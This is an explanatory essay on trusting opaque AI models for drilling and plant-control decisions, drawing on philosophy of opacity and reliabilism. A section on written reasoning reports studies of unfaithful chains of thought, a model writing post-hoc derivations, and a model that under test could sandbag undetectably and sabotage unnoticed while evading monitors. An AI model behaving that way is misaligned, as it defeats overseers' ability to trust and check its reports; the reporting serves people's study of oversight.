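# Relying on opaque AI models for critical industrial decisions

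## Industrial decisions and the models that inform them

Mining companies and industrial plant operators now use machine-learning models to help decide where to drill, when to service equipment and how to run a process. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that users can measure how often the models are right but cannot trace how they turn inputs into outputs. This opacity matters much more for critical decisions than for those where a mistake would do little harm.

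A critical industrial decision is a commitment of money, equipment or people's safety that is costly or impossible to reverse. The Stanford geoscientist Jef Caers similarly treats decisions as "irrevocable allocations of resources", distinct from mental constructs, in *The future of AI in critical mineral exploration* (2025), an essay he presents as a personal view. By this definition, a prediction is not yet a decision. If a model gives a site a 30% chance of holding copper, the company has not yet committed anything. It does so when it pays a contractor to drill there.

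### From a region to a drill hole

A company looking for copper starts with far more ground than it could drill and narrows it in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration* (Taghipour, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026), a review that has not yet passed peer review, describes these stages, according to a summary by the materials-science news site AZoM. In area selection, the company uses regional geology, satellite images and coarse geophysical surveys to pick out broad, promising regions across hundreds of kilometres. In target generation, at a scale of tens of kilometres, geologists turn each kind of data (rock maps, magnetic surveys, soil chemistry, old written reports) into an "evidence layer", a map of one property, and stack the layers so that every location has a value for each. Machine learning is used mostly at this stage. In target testing, at a scale of up to about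 a kilometre, the company examines drill core to check whether the predicted deposit is there.

At every stage, according to Caers, a company decides what data to acquire next or whether to walk away. The costs grow as the search area shrinks, and drilling is by far the most expensive step. In one search he describes, for nickel, copper and cobalt in Canada, the map used to pick out the promising district had cells five kilometres across, while the images that guided geologists on the ground resolved 30 centimetres. A company can use a map as coarse as the first to choose which district to visit, but not to decide where to drill.

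A single new data point can be expensive in mineral exploration. In 2023, the exploration company KoBold Metals was drilling at Mingomba, a Zambian copper deposit that lies more than 1,200 metres down in most places. Its president, Josh Goldman, told the industry site Mining For Zambia that one hole there cost about $1 million and took about three months when things went well. Fewer than half of the holes drilled by earlier owners had reached the target depth, and defining the deposit would take dozens more. At that rate, three dozen holes would cost $36 million and keep five rigs busy for nearly two years. The mine itself would probably need over $1 billion. These are the company's own figures for an unusually deep deposit, and shallow holes cost much less.

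### What a predictive model takes in and returns

Suppose the company divides its district into square cells. For each cell, it knows the distance to the nearest fault, the strength of the magnetic field and the copper content of the soil. These measurements are the model's inputs, or features. Some cells also have a label, such as "deposit" or "barren", that records what mining or drilling found there. The model is a mathematical function that turns a cell's features into a score between 0 and 1. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters.

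A neural network, the most common kind of opaque model, starts training with more or less arbitrary parameters. The network scores every labelled cell, and the training program measures how far the scores are from the labels, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the total error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Other kinds of model use different arithmetic but are also fitted to labelled examples. The developers then test the model on labelled cells they held back from training, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce the labels it has seen without learning any relation that holds elsewhere. In use, the model takes the features of an undrilled cell and returns a score. The scores of all the cells together form a prospectivity map, which ranks locations by how likely they are to hold a deposit.

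Exploration models have few labelled examples to learn from. *MineTRACE* (2026), which describes a system for scoring locations across a whole state, uses 9.35 million chemical assays but only 3,420 known mines and deposits, spread over eight commodities. Many projects have far less data. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) puts the typical exploration dataset at a few hundred to a few thousand samples, clustered around places where someone has already looked. The negative labels are also doubtful, because ground with no known deposit may just be untested. A developer who labels it "barren" may be training the model to reject the kind of deposit the company wants to find.

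Some models predict a quantity rather than return a yes-or-no score. *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (Veshchezerova, Barashov and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network for Kogodai, a copper prospect in eastern Kazakhstan. The network was trained on data from 45 drill holes, a set of trenches, and electrical surveys that measure how well the ground holds a charge and resists a current. Sulfide minerals affect both properties. The network predicts the copper grade of each block of rock and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The researchers, who work for the technology company Terra Quantum and for the venture exploring the prospect, offer the results as help in planning drill holes, not as an estimate of how much copper is there.

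### Finding patterns, predicting, planning

Kogodai and *MineTRACE* both use supervised learning, which predicts from labelled examples. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. For example, an algorithm sorts rock samples into groups of similar chemistry, and a geologist then works out what the groups mean. *QueryPlot* (2026) cites a study that did this in the search for zinc. Caers expects a great deal from such methods because people are poor at seeing patterns that involve four or more variables, and such a pattern may suggest a geological hypothesis that nobody had considered.

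A planning system chooses actions. It needs data, a goal, a list of possible actions, and a way to predict the result of each. It returns the next step or a whole sequence, and it can revise the sequence as results arrive. In exploration, the goal may be to hit ore or to learn the most from the next hole, and these goals can call for different holes. Such systems are still rare in the field. Caers counts only one significant application, the drilling at Mingomba, to which his own research group contributed.

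How to judge whether a system is right depends on which of these jobs it does. A company can check a prediction by drilling. A geologist cannot check a grouping of rock samples directly, because there is no correct grouping to compare it with, and can only judge whether it proved useful. A plan is harder to judge than either, because the company sees how its chosen sequence of holes turned out but not how the alternatives would have gone. A vendor's claim that its AI "works" may therefore rest on different kinds of evidence.

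Industrial plants use the same families of methods, but at different levels of their systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, covers operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. It groups a plant's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at the bottom to business networks at the top. Predictive models typically run at the lower levels, where they detect faults or forecast maintenance needs. Large language models, which are trained on text and generate it, typically run at the top, using data exported from the plant.

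### Two ways to be wrong

A predictive model can give a false positive, such as a promising site that turns out barren or an alarm with no fault behind it, or a false negative, where it misses a real deposit or fault. False positives are common in exploration. Caers observes that when companies search for ore beneath barren cover, they often drill an anomaly, hit nothing of interest, and move on to the next one without asking why. False negatives are harder to notice, because nobody drills the ground that a model has rejected, but they can cost more. Goldman gave Mining For Zambia the example of a company that misjudges where the best ore lies and sinks its shaft two kilometres from where it should have been.

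The balance between the two errors depends on where users set the cutoff, the score or grade above which they treat a location as a target. Geologists at Kogodai had earlier used 0.08% copper to outline mineralised ground and 0.15% to outline ore. With the same model, a team that raises its cutoff on the predicted grade from 0.08% to 0.15% will drill fewer barren blocks but miss more good ones.

A company should drill a site when the expected loss from skipping it is greater than the expected loss from drilling it. Let *p* be the chance that the site holds a deposit, *F* the cost of drilling a barren site, and *M* the net value lost by passing over a real deposit. The company should then drill when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a wasted hole costs $1 million and a missed deposit $19 million, the company should drill at any chance above 5%, and most of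 its holes will fail. A long run of barren holes therefore does not prove that a model is bad. The rule assumes that the model's score is a true probability, but many scores only rank sites from better to worse.

Plants face the same trade-off with alarms. CISA warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators into making errors, while operators who rely on a model may miss problems it fails to detect.

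### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a model a part, small or large, in a decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) already treated automation of the operator's task in steering underwater vehicles as a matter of degree in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Four degrees of delegation cover most industrial cases.

| Degree | The model's part | The person's part | Example |
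|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Returns scores or forecasts | Weighs them with other evidence and chooses | A prospectivity map on a geologist's desk |
| Recommends a default | Puts forward one option | Approves it or picks another | A drilling plan that awaits a manager's signature |
| Acts subject to veto | Proceeds unless someone objects | Watches, and can stop the action | A controller that displays a new temperature setting and applies it after five minutes |
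| Acts alone | Proceeds without approval | Reviews the results afterwards | A controller that adjusts valves continuously |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale, with five levels defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The largest step on any such scale is from recommending to acting. Before that step, a model's mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which grades how much independence an organisation allows its AI agents, places the step at the third of its five levels, where a failure becomes an action instead of bad advice. In the table, it falls between the second and third rows.

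A company can decide how much to delegate to a model independently of how capable the model is. Feng and colleagues point out that a highly capable system can be required to consult its user before every step, and that a less capable one can safely run unattended on a simple, narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy, the extent to which a system operates without its user, from agency, which depends on what the system is able to do. In a plant, for example, a maintenance model that can read sensor data but not send commands cannot open a valve, even if it runs unsupervised.

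Some companies already let AI control industrial equipment directly. In Yokkaichi, the Japanese company ENEOS uses an AI controller from the automation firm Yokogawa to run a distillation column that produces butadiene. According to Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, Yokogawa, which sells the controller, and its customer ENEOS reported that in a field test it kept the product within specification and cut steam use by 40% without operator intervention, and ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023.

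### A drill target and a control action

A model can help choose where to drill a hole at Mingomba and how to adjust a valve at Yokkaichi. These decisions differ in ways that affect how far a company should trust the model.

Reversibility is the least straightforward of these. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A company cannot undrill a hole or recover the million dollars it spent, but the loss stops there, and the company can decide not to drill another. Most control actions are easy to undo, because an operator who dislikes a new setting can restore the old one. A few, however, start a release or a fire before anyone can restore anything. Drilling a hole is therefore usually less reversible than moving a valve, but the worst valve movement does far more damage than the worst hole.

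Drilling and plant control differ more clearly in speed. Drilling takes months, and geologists have time to debate a target beforehand and to stop a hole that goes badly, whereas a controller acts continuously. *Towards Autonomous Operations* (2022), a Society of Petroleum Engineers presentation, estimates that a typical oil and gas plant has 40,000 to 50,000 signals and 20,000 to 25,000 alarms, and that an operator can attend to only a few of them at a time. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

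The result of drilling a hole arrives late but is hard to dispute, because the core either contains copper or does not. A company gets few such results, and only from the places it chose to drill. Sensors in a plant return readings within seconds or minutes, so engineers can soon tell whether a controller holds the temperature steady. They learn much less about accidents, because a controller may run for years without encountering the rare combination of conditions in which it would fail, and its good record until then gives no warning of the failure.

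The loss from a barren hole falls mostly on the company that drilled it and on its investors, who put up the money knowing that most prospects fail. Operational technology can harm people who never chose to take the risk. CISA's examples include systems that deliver chemical agents, control dams and wastewater treatment, and direct road traffic. Workers, neighbours and customers bear part of the risk from these systems, usually without any say in which model the operator installs.

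These differences don't correspond neatly to industries. A maintenance forecast that an engineer reviews the following week is more like a drill target than a valve movement. Deciding whether to build a mine draws on the same data as deciding where to drill, but building the mine commits over a thousand times as much money and puts people underground.

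## What it means for a model's reasoning to be poorly understood

A model may be a black box because its vendor keeps its workings secret, because nobody on the staff has the training to understand it, or because even its developers cannot say why it ranks one site above another. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company can often end secrecy by contract, and it can make up for a lack of training by hiring a specialist. Neither step helps with the third source, which lies in the model's scale and form. Burrell traced it to a mismatch between machine learning, which optimises over a very large number of variables at once, and human reasoning, which works with a few meaningful factors.

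Even a small model's reasoning can be hard to understand when all its parameters are known. Suppose a neural network takes 20 measurements for each cell of a map, passes them through two fully connected layers of 100 units each and returns one score. It has 12,301 parameters. A geologist could print them all and reproduce any score with a calculator, but would be unlikely to find one that represents "close to a fault".

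### Following the steps and understanding the whole

The standard philosophical definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Humphreys argues that most large simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many steps for any person or group to examine. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person examining them.

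Whether a model's reasoning counts as poorly understood depends largely on which of its steps are considered relevant. Humphreys accepts that a step in a proof may matter to one mathematician and be trivial to another, and that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know how it works inside. An engineer who thinks only a model's test results matter will consider few of its internal steps relevant, while one who has to find out why a controller failed will consider many relevant.

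The geologist with the printout faces a different difficulty, because following every step of the arithmetic would not explain the score. Creel criticizes Humphreys on this point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, arguing that tracing a program line by line need not reveal how the steps combine or how much each contributes. Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a computation, and a person can know any one of them without knowing the others.

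Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers know the algorithm that trains a neural network because they chose it, but they don't know, in any usable form, the algorithm that the network learns.

Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that their field had not noticed. Creel uses the case to show why structural opacity matters. The case also supports testing, because the scientists found the errors when two outputs disagreed, not by reading the code.

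Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics, and studying the algorithm would not reveal the error. An exploration team could introduce a similar error by loading soil assays for one district in parts per million and for the next in per cent, which would put the values out by a factor of 10,000. Of the three kinds of transparency, run transparency is the easiest to get from a neural network. Operators who cannot explain why a plant's controller produced a setting can still record the sensor readings, the model version and the command sent.

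### Sullivan's objection

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that the main limit on the understanding people can gain from a model is "link uncertainty", not complexity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents.

Thomas Schelling's simulation of housing segregation, which he first ran with coins on a checkerboard, is an example of a simple model. Each coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. After enough moves the board is segregated, although the rule does not require any coin to have a majority of its own type around it. Anyone can follow the rule, but the model only showed how segregation could arise. It did not explain segregation in any actual city until years later, when researchers found limited evidence that preferences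 like the one in the rule influence where people live.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy. Dermatologists already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance bears on whether it is cancerous, so the link between what the network detects and the disease is well supported, at least for white skin, on which its developers mostly trained it. Another, Deep Patient, predicts future illness from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often patients were tested did not help predict the disease. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. The last network, given five photographs of each person, could tell which of two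 men was gay 91% of the time and which of two women was gay 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. Yet they acknowledged that many of the features it used were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of dating-site pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

The Deep Patient case has a counterpart in mining. Because exploration data are so clustered, a network could learn where companies tend to drill rather than where deposits are, and still score well on held-back cells from the same region. The company would discover the problem only when it used the model in unexplored areas.

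Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, notes that others commonly echo Sullivan's view. That view has two limits in an industrial setting. Sullivan asks when a model helps scientists understand a phenomenon, whereas a mining company may be content to find copper without understanding why it is there. Her argument also requires that the model not be a complete black box. She relies on saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, to expose cases such as a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Attribution methods such as SHAP, which divide a model's score among its inputs, can serve the same purpose. A weak link between the model and the phenomenon may cause the harm, but opacity makes that weakness harder to find, so a company has reason to worry about both.

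### Unpredictability, error and uncertainty about the rock

Opacity is distinct from unpredictability, though the two are easily confused. Schelling's segregation model moves coins around a board by a simple rule, yet nobody can say which squares each type of coin will end up on without running the model. A trained neural network is opaque but usually repeatable, since the same measurements give the same score. An operator can therefore often know what a neural-network controller will do in a situation it has handled before without knowing why.

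A transparent method can also be wrong. Suppose two drill holes 200 metres apart return 0.4% and 0.8% copper. The simplest estimate of the grade halfway between them is the average, 0.6%. Anyone can follow this calculation, but the estimate could be wrong if a fault between the holes has cut off the ore. An opaque model that had learned the signs of such faults might do better.

Nobody knows the true grade at the midpoint, whatever method they use. A third hole would reduce that uncertainty, unlike even a complete understanding of the model. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) notes that people who learn why a model behaved as it did may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong or lacks the information needed for the task. The paper proposes that developers also estimate and communicate how uncertain each prediction is. If a company's geologists are unsure about the rock, it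 should pay for data, because an interpretability consultant will be of little use.

### Four cases

A vendor might sell a secret scoring rule that adds up weighted points for five measurements. The rule is opaque to its buyers but not essentially opaque, because the vendor understands it completely. If the buyers can set the inputs freely and see exact scores, they can work out the rule without the vendor's help. A linear rule with five weights and a constant has six unknowns, so six well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Creel excludes this kind of opacity from her analysis, which covers only what puzzles skilled people with full access.

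A large physics simulator, such as one that predicts how groundwater will flow into a mine, can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. Engineers know the equations and wrote the code, but they cannot survey all the steps of a run, so the simulator is essentially opaque by Humphreys's definition. It may also be functionally opaque. Creel describes how climate models accumulate "kludges", local patches that keep the program working but have no basis in theory, until the code no longer matches the algorithm on paper. The simulator still has an advantage over a neural network, because scientists have tested its basic equations in many other settings. For the philosopher Beisbart, a method is more opaque the harder it is for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that measure, the simulator is less opaque than a neural network of the same size, since an engineer can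 at least explain a rise in inflow by a rise in pressure.

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. Creel's categories do not fit a drug, which has no algorithm or code. Sullivan's idea of an uncertain link does fit, but it needs to be stated more precisely, because whether the link is uncertain depends on which claim the evidence is meant to support. Trials can give strong evidence that a drug helps patients but almost none about its mechanism.

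The reasons that people and language models give for a decision can support it without having caused it. In a video explainer for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Legge (2026) gives the popular contrast that people can explain their thought process when asked and AI mostly cannot. A geologist with a hunch about a hillside may point to rusty staining and quartz veins when a colleague asks about it. The colleague can check these features, and they may be good reasons to drill. But they may have come to mind only after the question, and the geologist cannot observe whether they produced the hunch. By Humphreys's definition, the hunch can therefore be opaque even to the person who has it, which is a separate matter from how good such judgments are.

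### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A manager who receives a recommendation with two pages of these steps may take them for a record of the model's reasoning. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for the steps to be a true record, the prompt should affect the answer through them. If the prompt can also affect the answer while bypassing the steps, the text may be plausible and even agree with the answer without representing the computation that produced it.

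Researchers often test for shortcuts by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, and, if the model switches to that option, check whether it mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of this test for 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn of the hint. By a keyword count, it was acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. These figures are approximate, since Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

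Some researchers think such tests class too much reasoning as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false, because no short text can list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of cases as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results. When they replaced the written reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of these "unfaithful" cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, which suggests that the reasoning had some influence on the answer.

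They also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose with *k* when the hint was hidden in metadata or conveyed by a visual mark. The result supports their claim that omission is sometimes a matter of selection, but it is less reassuring for a user, who normally reads only one chain of thought. If 10% of independent samples mention a hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen does is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, but a user who reads one sample has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of it.

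Even a complete chain of thought does not show which of its steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance. They stopped a model at each step, had it continue 50 times from that point, and calculated the share of continuations that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much it raised or lowered that share. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in nearly the same words, that it might have made an error. One remark left the share unchanged. The other led the model to a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. Other language models that read the text identified the important steps better than chance but well short of what was possible. A model trained for this task did well on responses that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on those that ended in a right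 one.

When small models solved competition mathematics problems, nearly every response contained at least one step that changed the likely answer, whereas responses to easy problems often had none. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written reasoning and observes whether the rest follows them. It also finds that the role of the text depends on the difficulty of the task. A model's explanation may therefore be a worse guide to how it made a routine maintenance forecast than to how it solved a problem it could not have solved without writing out the steps.

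### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can so far only partly check a model's written reasoning against the computation in its network. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced circuits, groups of connected components that perform a computation together, in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases the model had written a plausible derivation for an answer it had already been given, but the circuits showed that the answer came from a different computation, which the text did not reveal.

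Other methods translate a network's intermediate states into words. Zaman and Srivastava used one to follow ideas related to a hint through the layers of a model that never mentioned the hint. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares these translations across layers and across stages of the written reasoning. It reports that signs of faithfulness lie in how content moves through the network rather than in any single layer. These studies recover particular concepts and some of the routes they take, but none turns a large model into a list of rules that an engineer could inspect before using the model.

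The written reasoning of at least one leading model has become less useful for supervision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, had lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect misconduct from a model's chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported that the model's documentation called the decrease "substantial". Astra was better able to control what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors, and that it had seen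 no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also said that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

Astra also does part of its computation without putting it into words. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, explains that the model uses "recurrent depth", in which a block of the network processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and the safety overview does not attribute the decrease to the new design. Whatever the cause, a plant operator who plans to supervise an AI agent by reading its reasoning cannot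 assume that a more capable model will be easier to follow.

### What to expect of a subsurface model

The networks that predict ore grades generally produce no written reasoning. Some developers of these models say users should not expect full mechanistic interpretability, meaning an account of how each part of the network contributes to its output. Their networks may have hundreds of millions of parameters or more, and unlike a physics simulator, they have no explicit governing equations a geologist could consult. The developers do think users should be able to question a prediction in geological terms. If a model predicts copper well beyond the last drill hole, a geologist should be able to identify a trend, a structure or a signal in the data that could account for it.

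This safeguard is a reasonable minimum, and it would catch a model that had only learned the outline of an old survey. But it is weaker than it sounds, because an experienced geologist can find a plausible structure behind many predictions, including false ones. A structure that would explain the copper also may not be what determined the model's score.

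## The argument that tested performance is enough

A geologist who cannot tell what determined a model's score may still know how often the model has been right. Some philosophers hold that a good enough record justifies acting on the score. Their argument has three premises:

1. Relying on a model is justified when its expected loss is lower than that of the best available alternative.
2. People can measure a model's reliability without understanding how the model works. Reliability is how often the model is right, or safe, under the conditions in which they will use it.
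3. The usual alternative, expert judgment, is itself opaque and is often less accurate.

If all three hold, opacity alone is no reason to reject a model. A company whose geologists pick better targets than its model should still follow the geologists. Mitchell similarly claims in a 2025 article in *Philosophy & Technology* that opacity should not entirely rule out trust in AI, but leaves other objections open.

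### A break-even calculation for drilling

Suppose each hole in a district costs $1 million to drill and a discovery is worth $50 million before subtracting that cost. If the chance of a discovery is *p*, the expected profit from one hole, in millions of dollars, is 50*p* − 1, so drilling pays when *p* is above 2%. If the company's geologists succeed once in 100 holes, each hole loses $0.5 million on average. A model that raises the chance to 3% turns this loss into an expected gain of $0.5 million.

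A company that rejects the model can choose not to drill, which has an expected result of zero and is better than drilling the geologists' targets. Compared with not drilling, the model is worth $0.5 million a hole, half of what it is worth compared with the geologists' targets.

If the company takes the model to a new district where its success rate falls to 1%, each hole again loses $0.5 million on average. The company may not know before drilling whether the 3% rate will carry over. If it gives this a probability of *q* and expects a rate of 1% otherwise, its chance of a discovery per hole is 1% + *q* × 2%, which is above the break-even rate of 2% only when *q* is more than one half. So even an excellent record in the old district does not justify drilling in the new one unless the record is more likely than not to carry over. The company can do this calculation without knowing how the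 model works, but it needs some basis for its estimate of *q*.

A project with an expected gain can also have a large chance of failure. At a 3% success rate, drilling 20 holes has an expected gain of $10 million but a 54% chance (0.97^20) of finding nothing. A large mining company can absorb that result, but a small one with only $20 million would be bankrupt, so it might reasonably decline the project or sell a share of it. The comparison of expected losses has to count bankruptcy as a loss beyond the money spent on drilling.

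### London's argument from medicine

Much of the support for the argument comes from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments, such as lithium, that they could test but not explain. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the philosopher Alex John London observes that professionals routinely overestimate how well they predict and undervalue actuarial methods, which combine data by a fixed rule.

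London has also argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. London thinks medicine's knowledge of causes is much less complete than that of fields like structural engineering, which people who want such a requirement often have in mind. A structural engineer can explain the design of a bridge from a well-tested theory of loads and materials, but doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Some treatments that did come with an explanation turned out to be harmful. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that where theory is this weak, a careful test is better evidence than an explanation, and choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler can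 lead to deaths.

Mineral exploration is more like medicine than bridge-building in this respect. Geologists have theories of how metals become concentrated in rock, but they can rarely predict from theory alone where a deposit lies. Plant engineers can often check a proposed control action against reliable theory, because they know the equations that govern heat and pressure in a distillation column. London's reasoning therefore supports using an opaque model to pick drill targets more than it supports using one to control a column.

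London does not think that high accuracy justifies every use of a model. In one well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Critics took the case as a reason to prefer models that doctors can inspect. London thinks the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care.

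A plant could make the same mistake. Suppose engineers inspect the oldest pumps every week, so those pumps rarely fail. A model trained on the plant's records will correctly rate them as low-risk. If a manager stops the inspections because of that rating, the pumps will start to fail. Testing the model on held-back records would not expose the problem, because those records also describe pumps that engineers were inspecting.

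London proposes testing decisions as well as predictions. He would limit each model to tasks for which it has been validated, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and compare it with current practice in trials that measure patients' outcomes. These trials would also show when an accurate model fails to help because people misread or ignore its output. A plant could run such a trial by cutting inspections on a few unimportant pumps. It could not run one on a change that might cause an explosion, and inspecting the model may be one of the few ways to find a mistake there in time.

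### Computational reliabilism

London's examples show that people do rely on things they cannot explain. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) offer a theory of what makes a belief based on an opaque process justified rather than lucky. They call it computational reliabilism and developed it for computer simulations.

The theory adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next one will probably be good too, but an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. The person doesn't have to be able to follow the simulation's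 steps, so even a process that is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense can justify a belief.

The evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the process. The four sources Durán and Formanek name include verification and validation, in which engineers check that the code correctly solves the intended equations and compare the results with measurements of the real system. Another source is the history of similar methods, including their failures. Experts also contribute by approving the assumptions and judging which results are plausible.

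The remaining source is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether models built in different ways agree. Durán and Formanek cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. This agreement is a reason to trust the predicted timing. Agreement between two prospectivity maps may mean less, because models trained on the same few drill holes can share the same error.

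This dependence on outside evidence is awkward for exploration companies. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge on its own a rather weak source of reliability because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rank verification and validation above it. They accept, however, that climate science has to rely more on experts because scarce data make validation difficult. An exploration company with a few dozen drill holes can likewise validate little, and will depend heavily on its geologists' opinion of whether the map looks right. Its trust in the model would then rest on the same expert judgment that the model is supposed to improve on.

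The methods used to establish reliability must also be reliable. Schelling's segregation model, for example, gives untrustworthy results if a faulty random-number generator sets its starting positions. Durán and Formanek therefore ask researchers to give reasons for trusting each method they use, but admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) extend the theory to medical AI and argue that demands for transparency lead to a similar regress. If a separate program explains a skin-cancer classifier's output in terms of a mole's size, shape and colour, doctors have to trust that program too. It may be as opaque as the classifier and may leave out variables that mattered. This is a serious objection to explanation programs, but it applies less to models simple enough to follow directly, which the computer scientist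 Cynthia Rudin wants people to use for high-stakes decisions.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) compares transparency with computational reliabilism, using the example of an algorithm that labels suspects as criminals or non-criminals. According to the paper, transparency would justify believing the label, while computational reliabilism would flag the algorithm as unreliable. The example shows that a visible rule can be worthless. But few people who want transparency think that seeing a rule is enough to justify believing its output. Many want to see the rule so that they can check whether it is bad.

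### The evidence on experts

The strongest evidence against expert judgment comes from studies of people. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies in health and human behaviour that compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the information in their head, with mechanical prediction, which applies a formula or other fixed procedure to the same kind of information. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health predictions from a 56-year period, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

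These results support using a formula much more than they support using an opaque one. The statistical methods in this research include simple equations and tables that are easy to follow. A company could accept all the findings and decide to replace its geologists' overall impressions with a short scoring rule. The research also suggests that people are better at gathering information than at combining it. If the same is true in exploration, geologists should still decide what to measure and how to describe the rock, even if a model combines the information.

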